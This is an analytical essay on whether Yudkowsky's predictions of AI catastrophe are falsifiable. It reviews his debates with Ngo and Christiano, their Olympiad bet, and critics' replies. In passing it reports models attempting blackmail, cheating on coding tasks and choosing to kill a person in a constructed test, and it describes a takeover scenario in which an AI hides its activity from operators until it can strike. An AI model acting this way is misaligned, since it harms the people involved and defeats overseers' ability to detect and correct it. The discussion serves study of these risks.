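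Yudkowsky also suspected Open Philanthropy of using hindsight to fit its theory to the past. Some theories, he wrote, contain informal parameters that people can argue about once they know the outcome. Christiano had said something similar about him three months earlier. The fictional Open Philanthropy notices this and says he should try turning the argument against himself.

The Bio Anchors report's track record partly tests Yudkowsky's claim that the path is unpredictable. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and that current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Yudkowsky had said the report's timelines were too long, so by current opinion he was right about the direction. The same article credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve with scale and predicting the current boom, and says that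 where people challenged her assumptions, events mostly supported her. If that is correct, some important features of the path were predictable in 2020 from a model that Yudkowsky wanted to discard. He could call them rare exceptions, but he did not identify them himself.

### The case for keeping quiet

Yudkowsky also has a reason for silence that does not depend on ignorance. It came up when he and Ngo discussed biological comparisons. Yudkowsky said that learning anything specific about how AGI would work should make the comparisons look worse. Ngo replied that his experience had been the opposite. He had once been persuaded that humans had rapidly surpassed other apes and that AI would make a similar leap, but the details convinced him that a sudden shift in human culture explained part of the human leap and that AI training would involve nothing similar.

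Soares pointed out that Ngo wanted Yudkowsky either to withdraw the claim or to clarify it. Yudkowsky said he had specific ideas about how to get AGI that went beyond making existing networks larger. He argued that if a theory of AGI capabilities is true, "it is a disservice to Earth to speak it", and if it is false, an argument based on it is unsound. He also avoids naming promising ideas in the December essay. His example of a possible advance there is mixture-of-experts, a technique that divides a network into specialised parts, and he explains that he would not have drawn attention to it if he thought it was promising.

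This is a sensible policy for someone who believes that faster progress will kill everyone, and a biologist who discovered how to make a virus deadlier might do the same. But if Yudkowsky names only the techniques he expects to fail, any that succeed will count against him in public, while his correct private guesses will never appear. Other people can't correct for this by assuming that his private guesses are good.

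Secrecy also doesn't explain the lack of forecasts that would help nobody build anything. Engineers would get no useful ideas from a probability that world output will grow by 10% in some year, or that AI revenue will pass a certain figure. Yudkowsky could even leave a sealed copy of a technical prediction with someone he trusted, who could later confirm whether it came true without revealing it.

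### What the end implies about the middle

A correct theory of an endpoint would normally also let us predict something about the path to it. An astronomer who says an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will be next Tuesday. A climate forecast for 2100 can't be used to predict tomorrow's weather, but it usually comes with a forecast for 2040.

One exception is an atom with a half-life of one minute, which will almost certainly decay within an hour but gives no sign beforehand. Physicists know the half-life because they have watched other atoms of the same kind decay. In these examples, people can be confident about the end either because they can track progress towards it or because they have seen the same process end before. Nobody has seen the process end with AI, so if the path is also uninformative, all the confidence has to come from theoretical argument.

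Fast takeoff is also partly a claim about the path, since it says that world output will stay on trend until the end. Yudkowsky expects this partly because he thinks output tends to return to its trend. He can defend his prediction that AI will kill everyone by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than paths, but he can't use that argument to defend his prediction that it will happen suddenly.

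Ngo's questions showed that Yudkowsky's theory implied more about the middle of the path than he had volunteered. Ngo asked how far AI could get at science without much general intelligence, and they settled on a person at the 10th percentile of human intelligence as the comparison. Yudkowsky suspected that the methods of the day would reach their limit below that level, which Ngo called a strong prediction. Yudkowsky also thought it would be quite weird if there were a long period in which AIs could hold humanlike conversations and were ambitious enough to run their own companies, but were still not much good at science.

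Ngo had difficulty turning this into an experiment. One possible test was whether a later model could debate an economics professor and hold a reasonable position. Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new, and said that repeating points from the internet would not show an ability to do science. His view did not seem to rule out AI papers that passed peer review either, because he didn't trust peer review and remembered that MIT students had already fooled journals with machine-written nonsense. Ngo thought this position was not unreasonable but made tests harder to find. So Yudkowsky did make claims about the middle of the path, but he used terms such as "science" and "general intelligence" that the two men could not agree how to measure.

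The argument about betting continued after the dialogues. A researcher who had tried and failed to arrange a bet with Soares complained that Christiano's attempts with Yudkowsky had produced only one, on the Mathematical Olympiad, which seemed to him to have little to do with the danger. A defender replied that an endpoint is easier to predict than the path to it. He said Yudkowsky had never claimed to foresee the field year by year, or he would have demonstrated that skill in 2010 or 2015. The defender added that Yudkowsky had repeatedly offered to bet against a collection of Christiano's predictions, even where he had no rival prediction. The researcher was not persuaded. He said Christiano would have had to risk being wrong, while Yudkowsky judged the results against a standard known only to himself.

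Yudkowsky could have met this objection by putting a number on the collection as a whole, since "the path will be surprising" is testable once he specifies how surprising. Suppose Christiano gives each of ten independent events an 80% chance, and Yudkowsky, who expects more surprises but can't say where, gives each 60%. Christiano then thinks there is an 88% chance that at least seven will happen, and Yudkowsky thinks there is a 38% chance. If at least seven happen, the Bayes factor is 2.3 in Christiano's favour, and if fewer happen, it is about 5 in Yudkowsky's.

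### The charge returns in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares made the endpoint argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that the middle part of the book is a story about how disaster might happen, with the caveat that this is only an example and nobody can know for sure. Yudkowsky had similarly complained in 2021 that people treated any scenario he sketched as if his whole worldview depended on it.

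The book's central claim about AI motives has the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the preferences of a mature AI are "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned ...". These claims are consistent, just as I can predict that my lottery ticket won't win without being able to predict the winning numbers. But a lottery draw isn't biased towards my ticket, whereas AI developers are trying to produce preferences that suit us. The main question is therefore whether training gives them enough control to do so.

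In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky's view largely avoids falsifiable predictions. They cofounded Mechanize, an AI company, and say that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. Barnett had plotted GPT-3 against earlier language models in the 2021 comment thread. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that nobody would have predicted. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can only adjust genes, which hold little of what a brain contains, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child among people who all consider it immoral to lend money at interest, since the child will almost certainly come to think so too.

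They argue that a forecast is credible only if it follows from a theory with evidence behind it. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand to see an unfriendly superintelligence before believing in one, but they call a theory of deep learning "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems and none that anyone can test on earlier ones. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models, or how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and later maintained that their theories had always been compatible with both.

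Yudkowsky and Soares cite existing AI systems as evidence in the book's online appendix. They list six kinds of bad behaviour, including Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and several models choosing to kill a person in a hypothetical scenario constructed by Anthropic. They say the theory of "alien drives" predicts such behaviour and the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice does not. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human failings, and that these incidents are rare.

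Bayes factors help to separate the two disputes. Suppose incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by 2025 if the alien-drives theory is true, and a 45% chance if niceness is easy. The incidents then favour alien drives by a factor of two. If there had been none, their absence would have favoured easy niceness by a factor of 5.5 (0.55/0.10), so Yudkowsky and Soares can count the bad behaviour as evidence only if they agree that good behaviour would have counted against them. Suppose the chance was also 90% under a third theory, that AIs pick up human drives from human writing. The incidents then can't distinguish that theory from alien drives. Barnett and colleagues make this point, but go further and think the incidents fit human drives better.

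Yudkowsky and Soares discount language models' good behaviour, calling the models "noisy sources of evidence" because developers have repeatedly trained them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of plotting to poison the office. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody trained the coworker to hand out cookies, and we know a lot about why people share food. But it shows that "this behaviour is compatible with bad motives" is a very weak argument for bad motives.

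The essay by Barnett and colleagues also contains some tension. They say the theory would most naturally predict that we catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and they observe that we rarely if ever do. If the theory predicts this, it is falsifiable and the evidence so far counts against it. To call the theory unfalsifiable, they have to accept that Yudkowsky and Soares never predicted that we would catch such plots.

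In his notes on "Takeoff Speeds", Yudkowsky argued that an AI's behavior can change abruptly even if its abilities have grown smoothly, because its incentives change abruptly. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators will not try anything, because it would get caught, but one that can hide everything will strike. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar division between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill us, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work on the first try in the second.

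Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp division between AIs that are easy to shut down and AIs that could take over the world. Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can notice problems and fix them. Defenders of the book reply that learning to align weak models doesn't remove the one critical try. Even if capability rises smoothly, there is a first system that could take over, and everything we know about its behaviour will come from systems that couldn't. The two sides disagree about how much we can learn from those weaker systems. Researchers can partly test this by leading a weak model to believe it has an opportunity and seeing what it does, as Anthropic did in its hypothetical scenario.

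Another reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, reposts the essay on the forum LessWrong with comments on its alleged errors. A more general answer, which people had already given to earlier versions of the charge, is that it applies equally to optimists. If both views predict the same things until it is too late, nothing we see beforehand can favour either. That is correct, but it means that only a better argument could change anyone's estimate of the chance of doom, whether that estimate is 5% or 95%.

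### Acting before the test

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argues that his theory can guide decisions beforehand even if only a catastrophe can test it. He borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If we picked up radio signals and saw a spaceship due to land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it today. Governments likewise plan for nuclear wars that nobody has fought. Waiting for proof would be absurd if everyone would be dead by the time it came, and even a modest probability of disaster can justify a good deal of preparation.

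But in Russell's example telescopes have already found the ship, while people still disagree about whether there is any evidence of a comparable threat from AI. The argument supports working on AI safety early, and many people who think extinction is far less likely than Yudkowsky does would accept it. It doesn't help them decide whether the probability is 10% or 95%, which matters for policies such as shutting down AI research everywhere. A shutdown would have large and fairly certain downsides, including the loss of any medical advances the research would have produced, so the case for it is much stronger at 95%. Yudkowsky can't support the higher figure with a series of similar forecasts that came true, because on his own account there are few opportunities to make such forecasts along the way.

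## Whether a general theory of intelligence must make new predictions

If Yudkowsky's confidence can't come from a record of successful forecasts, it has to come from his theory of how intelligence works. Ngo directed his version of the charge at that theory, asking what it had correctly predicted, in advance, about things people can already observe.

### Two powerful abstractions

Ngo opened his 14 September 2021 session with Yudkowsky by criticising Yudkowsky's early writing on recursive self-improvement. He thought it relied too much on one powerful abstraction and gave too little weight to how messy such abstractions get in the real world. By 2021 AI had come a long way without redesigning itself, largely because researchers had trained neural networks with far more computing power. Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky was repeating the mistake with consequentialism.

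Consequentialism here means the tendency of capable systems to select actions by their outcomes. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) discusses Shah's summary of how this tendency leads to disaster. A plan that changes the world has to anticipate obstacles and find ways round them, so a system that produces such plans must reason about consequences. Developers keep selecting systems that do more impressive things, and will eventually get one that reasons this way in general. Their selection doesn't determine the system's aims, and survival and power are useful for most aims. Shah agreed that such reasoning was a major danger, but he expected AI systems' rules of thumb to become less shallow gradually, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

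Yudkowsky denied that messiness had undermined his ideas about recursive self-improvement. He compared himself to someone with a theory about how an app will cope with a million users, at a company that fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. The theory may be perfectly good, but it didn't determine the outcome. He said he had always meant recursive self-improvement to explain how AI would go far beyond human level, not how it would reach that level.

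Ngo replied that such an argument needs another premise, that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said he had learned to state such premises aloud. Ngo then argued that if people had known in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have been less sure that recursive self-improvement was the key to the danger. He said the same would apply to consequentialism now, even if nobody knows what the next surprise will be. Yudkowsky thought another revolution was quite possible, but said that expecting it to bring particular benefits was like expecting to win the lottery because the first ball had come up 37.

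Both points are sound. An unknown surprise might make AI more dangerous, as Yudkowsky thinks the last one did, so it isn't in itself a reason for optimism. But Yudkowsky put the chance of our being saved by what he called a "miracle" at below 10%, mostly because he thought we were too unprepared to take advantage of one. To put it that low, he would have to be quite confident in the premise Ngo had identified.

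### Expected utility and the money pump

Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism is closely related to expected utility theory, which describes how a consistent agent chooses when it is unsure what will happen. Each possible outcome *o* has a utility U(*o*), a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all possible outcomes, where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a farmer gives a good harvest a utility of 10 and a poor one 2. A crop with a 70% chance of a good harvest and a 30% chance of a poor one has an expected utility of 7.6 (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2), so the farmer prefers it to a crop certain to produce a middling harvest with a utility of 6.

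One reason to choose like this is that other people can exploit an agent whose preferences run in a circle. Imagine somebody who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a bag of cherries, and the cherries to an apple, and will pay $1 for each improvement. They start with an apple. A trader sells them the cherries for the apple and $1, then the banana for the cherries and $1, then the apple back for the banana and $1. They now have the same apple and $3 less, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which is called a money pump. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few conditions, one of which rules out circles, will choose as if it were maximising expected utility.

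Bales sets out the argument that connects this to AI in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*. Very capable systems would avoid exploitation, so we should expect them to behave as if they were maximising expected utility. If the argument works, we learn something about machines that nobody has built yet, however they are built. Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo would understand the idea better after working out a few dozen times how to pump money from an inconsistent agent.

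But whether the agent has been exploited depends on what it wants. If the person with the apple enjoys swapping fruit, they have bought three pleasant swaps for $1 each and nobody has exploited them. Ngo asked Yudkowsky what a human utility function is supposed to be about, and what to make of somebody whose sense of honour leads them to turn down money. Yudkowsky suggested that honour might help steer such a person through time towards some destination, whether or not they think of it that way. That may well be right, but expected utility theory rules out very little behaviour until somebody specifies what the agent values.

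### What the theory had predicted

Ngo wanted evidence in the form of successful predictions, and asked whether economics had supplied any. Yudkowsky said such predictions were rare, because people had already made shallower predictions about the same things. He imagined an evolutionary psychologist who predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction, such as orgasms. A sceptic replies that this is common sense and not an advance prediction. But Yudkowsky said that no other theory of the mind specifically predicts it, and that the sceptic has forgotten how easily organisms could have wanted something else, such as to roll down hills.

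Ngo agreed that most of a good theory's predictions won't be new. But he said that people had derived plenty of novel predictions from evolution, and that he would find it "very strange" if a theory with such strong claims about things nobody could yet verify shed no light on anything they could verify. Yudkowsky answered that expected utility theory predicts that people will want some things more than others, think some things more likely than others, and act accordingly. If a regulation stops somebody from making money one way, the theory predicts that they will look for another.

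Ngo said any theory could do that. Yudkowsky replied that this was true only if somebody derived the predictions incorrectly. Ngo answered that they were disputing whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions correctly.

A made-up case shows why Ngo thought the timing mattered. An experiment has eight outcomes that seem equally likely to anyone without a theory. One theory implies only the third outcome. A second theory has eight versions, each implying a different outcome, and its supporters have no reason to favour any version. The third outcome occurs. The first theory gave it a probability of 1 and the second gave it 1/8 overall, so their Bayes factors against having no theory are 8 and 1. After the result, however, the second theory's supporters can present the version that implies the third outcome, which fits the result as well as the first theory does.

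An outsider who sees only the finished explanations can't tell these two theories apart, but one who had asked for a forecast beforehand could. Mathematically, it doesn't matter whether the explanation comes before or after the evidence, and a careful reasoner who knew how many versions each theory had wouldn't need the forecast. Ngo worried that people don't reason carefully about theories they find beautiful. He called falsifiable prediction approximately the only reliable protection against overestimating how well a theory fits what we already know.

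Yudkowsky said he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions that no rival made, just as he would love to have ten billion dollars. He carried on without one and adjusted his confidence. If his theory had been as well confirmed as thermodynamics, he would have dismissed hopes for safe AI as he would plans for a perpetual motion machine. Because it was not, he said how things looked to him and left open the possibility of a miracle. We have only two major examples of general optimisers, natural selection and humans. He thought people who declined to reason from these would end up relying on other theories without noticing.

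He also pointed out that political superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate, make well-calibrated predictions about much murkier matters without a clearly stated theory. This example rather helps Ngo, since we know that superforecasters are well calibrated because they recorded their forecasts and somebody scored them.

Yudkowsky had a better point about double standards. Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds" explains why its theories shouldn't be expected to retrodict how fast human ancestors progressed, and Yudkowsky doubted that Ngo had asked what those theories predicted. Ngo was willing to apply the test to himself. In a write-up of his views eleven days later, he argued that memorising more and more patterns leads gradually to general intelligence, and that this fitted the success of deep learning better than Yudkowsky's position did. He added that his argument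 "loses points for being post-hoc", since he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view before the GPT models came out. But Ngo claimed much less certainty than Yudkowsky, so he needed less evidence.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a dialogue about an investment company called Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated. The company has repaid its investors 144% after two years, and its spokesperson promises to do so again. A sceptic thinks it is a fraud that will collapse, but can't say that this will happen within two years, so the spokesperson calls the sceptic's theory unfalsifiable. Anyone who accepts this reasoning is likely to lose their savings, so Yudkowsky is right that we can't always wait for a dated forecast. But the fraud theory can also be tested now. If the company pays its old investors with new investors' money, an auditor who opens the books will find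 no profits, and Ngo was asking for a similar test of Yudkowsky's theory.

### Newton, Neptune and calculus

After the transcript came out, Yudkowsky explained his view more fully in a comment, which Shah and Yudkowsky reproduce with Ngo's answer. He thought Ngo was judging two different kinds of idea by the same standard. Newtonian gravity is an empirical theory, and it eventually yielded a famous advance prediction, the existence of Neptune. Probability theory is more like arithmetic or calculus. Yudkowsky argued that people should ask Newton how he knows the planets move as his equations describe, rather than ask him to show that calculus is powerful by pointing to a valuable object it has produced. In the same way, he thought Ngo should ask how we know that a real AI will end up looking like the abstraction.

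Observations can't refute expected utility theory as mathematics, but the claim that AI systems will approximate it is about the world and could be wrong. Arithmetic is similar. One plus one is two, but a litre of water mixed with a litre of alcohol makes slightly less than two litres, because the molecules pack together more closely. Arithmetic is still true, and the error is in assuming that the volumes add.

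Newton's theory of gravity is also a good test of what advance prediction adds. He published it in 1687, and physicists accepted it well before astronomers used it to find Neptune in 1846. It explained the shapes of the planets' orbits, the tides and the fall of objects on Earth, most of which people already knew about. It did so with one simple law, that the attraction between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Nobody could adjust that law separately for each planet, so each success was hard to fake.

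Retrodiction and simplicity supported Newton's theory of gravity well before the discovery of Neptune did. Uranus was straying from the path the theory predicted, so Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later tried the same explanation on Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, but nobody ever found the planet he proposed. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity accounted for the discrepancy, which astronomers had known about for decades, without an extra planet. This was also a retrodiction, but an impressive one because general relativity contained nothing that Einstein could adjust to get the right answer.

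So Yudkowsky is right that a theory can deserve confidence without a new prediction like the existence of Neptune. But gravity and relativity were precise, and Ngo doubted that consequentialism was. He replied that before asking whether an abstraction fits a case, he needed to know whether it made sense. When Yudkowsky called something a prediction of consequentialism, Ngo felt much as he would if the investor George Soros called something a prediction of "reflexivity", Soros's theory of how beliefs and markets affect each other. He couldn't tell whether he was hearing a theory or an evocative metaphor. Ngo thought the best solution would be for Yudkowsky to explain the whole abstraction, but this was difficult. He asked for impressive advance predictions instead, because he didn't think Soros could supply any.

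Ngo put evolution halfway between the two kinds of idea. It works very well for the origin of species, he said, but people easily go wrong when they apply it to culture. In the discussion that followed, he gave a more extreme example: if somebody asked him why fluid dynamics was wrong about the economy, he would hardly know where to start.

Other commenters thought this was too lenient toward Ngo. One, dxu, said that some theories follow so directly from what we already know that a critic has to show specifically where they fail, not just complain that they lack predictions. Ngo answered that this put the burden of proof on the wrong person, since people have also proposed grand theories connecting AI with capitalism, symbolic logic and ethics. He didn't object to Yudkowsky trusting his own intuitions, but was asking what outsiders should believe if they lacked the time to acquire them.

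### Bacteria as a test

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, tried to supply the kind of prediction Ngo wanted. A bacterium needs several resources, including amino acids, fats for its membrane, and energy, which it carries in a molecule called ATP. It can often turn one resource into another and back, because its surroundings are sometimes rich in one and sometimes in the other. Wentworth predicted that at any time we can assign each resource a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. He knew of no experiments on the question, so he offered this as an advance prediction.

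Suppose a cell can make one unit of A from one unit of B and one of ATP, and can also turn A back into B without recovering the ATP. Let *a*, *b* and *e* be the values of A, B and ATP to the cell. The cell should run the first reaction only if *b* + *e* is no greater than *a*, and the second only if *a* is no greater than *b*. Both conditions can't hold if ATP is worth anything. If *a* is 4, *b* is 2 and *e* is 1, the cell should make A. If B becomes scarce and its value rises to 5, the cell should make B instead. A cell that ran both reactions at once would use up ATP and have the same amounts of A and B as before.

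Any biologist could have guessed this much about two reactions. Wentworth's prediction is stronger for a whole network, because one set of values has to fit every reaction in it. He also sketched a version with uncertainty. If an organism stores fat, the fat's value should be a weighted sum of its values in the environments the organism might face later, and the weights should be consistent across everything it stores. The weights act as probabilities, so this is a prediction of expected utility theory and not just of utility theory.

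Wentworth expected some exceptions. Cells sometimes burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly to a change, especially when they are sending signals. If a metabolic network seemed to waste resources, he predicted that researchers would usually discover that the waste served a useful function. Another commenter objected that this sounded like a way to keep the theory even if the prediction failed. Wentworth said the fallback was falsifiable too. If researchers investigated the anomaly and found nothing new, it would be "a very big strike against expected utility theory".

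Le Verrier's two planets show that this approach is respectable and how it can fail. It is hard to decide when to stop looking, because biologists who find no purpose for a wasteful reaction can always suppose they have missed it. A fair test would specify in advance which networks to examine, how to measure waste, and what kinds of hidden benefit would count.

If Wentworth's prediction came true, it would support Yudkowsky's claims about AI only slightly. Wentworth said that the predictions are quite trivial to anyone who understands the theory deeply, since they amount to saying that organisms don't waste their resources. People who think Yudkowsky is completely wrong about AI would expect much the same from billions of years of natural selection, so the result would be about as likely under either view.

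Bacteria also don't plan. Wentworth thought a system could have consistent expected utilities without being a consequentialist, and that a consequentialist with plenty of resources could reach its goals while being quite inconsistent. Success with bacteria would show that selection can produce consistent trade-offs in something nobody designed. Yudkowsky's conclusion would still require showing that AI training has the same effect, that it produces systems which plan towards outcomes in the world, and that developers can't control which outcomes those are.

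### Predictions closer to AI

Another commenter suggested reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain rewards. Much of the field depends on the Bellman equation, which requires the value of a situation to equal the immediate reward plus the value of the best situation the agent can reach next. A program can start with random values, adjust them until they satisfy the equation, and end up playing well. DeepMind used this method to master Atari games. Ngo said he would need to think much more before deciding how far this supported Yudkowsky. It shows that the mathematics is useful to engineers who build it in, but Yudkowsky claims that something similar will appear even in systems whose designers did not.

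Yudkowsky had made that claim as an explicit prediction during the session. He said that if developers train a large neural network until it solves lots of novel problems, it will tend to weigh outcomes by how much it values them and possible futures by how likely they are, then roughly multiply the two to decide how to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. Ngo pointed out that he had asked for successful predictions, and this one had not yet come true. But it is much closer to the subject than bacteria are, and researchers can test it. They could offer a series of models the same choices between goods and gambles, and check whether the more capable models have circular preferences less often.

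A model that chooses consistently might still not have goals for the whole world. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will...*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of chess programs, which play relentlessly and far better than any human but have no preferences about anything outside the game. It also describes an agent that has no preferences between many states of the world, and avoids exploitation by refusing any action that would complete a money pump when combined with its earlier ones. Yudkowsky could reply that his argument never needed the theorem to hold exactly, and requires only that very capable systems pursue outcomes effectively. That position is reasonable, but it relies less on the argument from exploitation and more on observation.

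Yudkowsky did name an outcome that his view rules out. He described the task of making two strawberries that are identical down to the cells, but not the molecules, and putting them on a plate. He did not think anyone could get an AI to design a tiny machine or organism that does this without the world ending. The task would require inventing a new branch of engineering, and he expected the first AI able to do that to be a dangerous planner. If an AI completes the task and the world does not end, he will have been wrong about something important.

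## The forecasts and bets that were recorded, and their results

Yudkowsky could not think of any forecasts he had made between about 2008 and 2015 about AI short of general intelligence, so we can't test his view by looking up what he said beforehand about AlphaGo or GPT-3. The 2021 conversations are more useful because Christiano kept asking for numbers and both men occasionally gave them. The table lists statements that people could at least partly check by October 2026.

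| Statement | What had happened by October 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: EfficientZero, if real, falsifies Christiano's view of current AI | The gain was probably about fourfold, much like earlier years | Wrong, as he agreed |
| An AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025: Yudkowsky 16%, Christiano 8% | Two did, in 2025 | Favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1 |
| Christiano: 4% that an AI solves the hardest Olympiad problem by 2025 | None did, by his definition | Good, but he had no rival |
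| Yudkowsky: trillions in AI investment and revenue are "pretty darn prohibited" | Investment is nearing a trillion dollars a year, and revenue is far lower | Looks bad, but not settled |
| Christiano: Nvidia will lose its markup | Its profit margin had risen by 2025 | Wrong so far |
| Christiano: Codex starts below $10 million a year, then doubles yearly | Its main product earned at least twice that by 2024 | Too low |
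| Yudkowsky: doubts GPT-4 or GPT-5 will write correct science papers | Later models have produced correct mathematics | Too vague |
| Ngo: AI can do mathematics shallowly | AI does research mathematics | Right about mathematics; nobody can grade "shallowly" |
| Christiano: good real-time translation by 2024 | It existed | Mostly right |
| Christiano: one chance in three of self-driving Teslas in 2024 | Teslas still needed a driver's supervision | Reasonable |
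| Yudkowsky: world output stays on trend until the end | It grows about 3% a year | Right so far, but this doesn't separate the two views |

Most of the numbers are Christiano's, so he had more chances to be wrong.

### EfficientZero

Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero against Christiano's view in November 2021. The program needed about two hours of play (100,000 frames) to learn Atari games. DeepMind had trained an earlier program, MuZero, on 200 million frames, so at first sight EfficientZero might have been up to 2,000 times as efficient.

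The apparent gain shrank as people looked into it. Shah noticed that the paper claimed scores 2.7 or 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky replied that a ratio of scores meant little, and that they should ask how many frames the older method would have needed to catch up. Gwern estimated about four times as many. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, Christiano guesses that the field had improved fourfold and then twofold in the two preceding years, so another fourfold gain would not be strange. A small academic group, not MuZero, had held the record on this benchmark.

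Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy asked why Yudkowsky had not dropped his claim when he heard the fourfold estimate. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault. He had first expected a gain of 10 to 100 times, and he agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was the standard speed for software.

On 26 November Christiano listed three points in his favor: the gain looked much smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed, DeepMind had published similar results almost immediately, and DeepMind didn't seem to have cared much about this measure. He said he should get some credit each time something turned out to be boring. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and told him "you win a Bayes point".

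The result was too small to change anyone's mind about takeoff. But without Christiano's objection, Yudkowsky might well have kept citing EfficientZero alongside AlphaGo as an example of sudden progress. He acknowledged that it was fair to wonder whether he made similar mistakes when Christiano wasn't around to check.

### The Olympiad bet

EfficientZero was already public when Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about it. Later that month, in the comments beneath their September transcript, they found a disagreement about a future event involving the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which school students attempt six problems over two days. Each problem is worth seven points, and about one contestant in twelve wins gold.

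Yudkowsky suspected that theorem-proving programs needed a new idea, as Go programs had before AlphaGo. He could easily imagine some shocking results in 2023 and an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Christiano put the chance of that at about 1%. Yudkowsky then gave at least a 16% chance of a gold by the end of 2025. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus were giving 8% at the time.

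Christiano's first estimate for the end of 2025 was below 4%. He then reviewed ten recent Olympiads and found the task easier than he had expected. In some years a contestant could win gold by solving only four of the six problems, and he could imagine a very impressive program doing so in two of the ten. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% and gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem. If he had kept his first estimate, the gold medal would have favoured Yudkowsky by a factor of four.

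Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the Olympiad in question reached the gold standard under the contest's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. The two men were betting credibility. If Yudkowsky won, he would get one "bit" of credit, a Bayes factor of two (16/8). If Christiano won, he would get about an eighth of a bit, a factor of 1.1 (0.92/0.84). Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability, which would have raised the stakes for both, but ultimately took his figure as exactly 16%.

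Christiano chose problem 6 as the hardest problem, but problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. He thought combinatorics would be harder for machines.

This exception mattered in 2024. DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. They solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed, but not problem 3. Because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, problem 3 counted as the hardest. The programs also took up to three days on some problems, far longer than the contest allows.

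In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a system that had scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Both solved problems 1 to 5. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model produced no solution to problem 6, and Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that Google's system failed on the same problem. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it had used two 4.5-hour sessions, with no tools or internet. Christiano's exception didn't apply this time, so the event he had given a 4% chance did not happen in any of the four years.

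Traders on the prediction market Manifold had already argued about what would count as a win in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. One thought a new model should qualify if it could win gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Another answered that the terms required a model built before the contest. Christiano agreed with the second trader and said only the 2025 Olympiad could now settle the bet.

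He also addressed the confusion between "by the end of 2025", which was Yudkowsky's wording, and "before the 2025 IMO". He commented on Manifold that he would grow more suspicious if a company took a long time to report its result, since it might have adjusted its system after seeing the problems. OpenAI reported its result three days after the second exam, and Google reported its own two days later.

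Yudkowsky therefore won under either wording. A strict reader could still object that the original "IMO Grand Challenge", whose conditions Christiano borrowed, required open-source software and computer-checkable proofs, whereas the 2025 systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language. But both men had set aside the open-source condition, and Christiano's later restatement required only an AI built before the contest that could win gold.

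### What the medals say about takeoff

The bet's Bayes factor is two, so someone who had trusted the two men equally as forecasters should now favour Yudkowsky by at most two to one. Christiano first published this calculation as advice. After a reader objected that neither man had put much effort into the question, Christiano moved it to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much.

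Both men also thought gold was unlikely. The squared gap between forecast and result was 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning would have put the chance above 16%. He said this made him uneasy about the bet, because he wanted Yudkowsky to have the more unusual opinion. One reader put the chance at 30%. Another had found it at 58% on Manifold, and bet the price down to 40% because he thought it was much too high.

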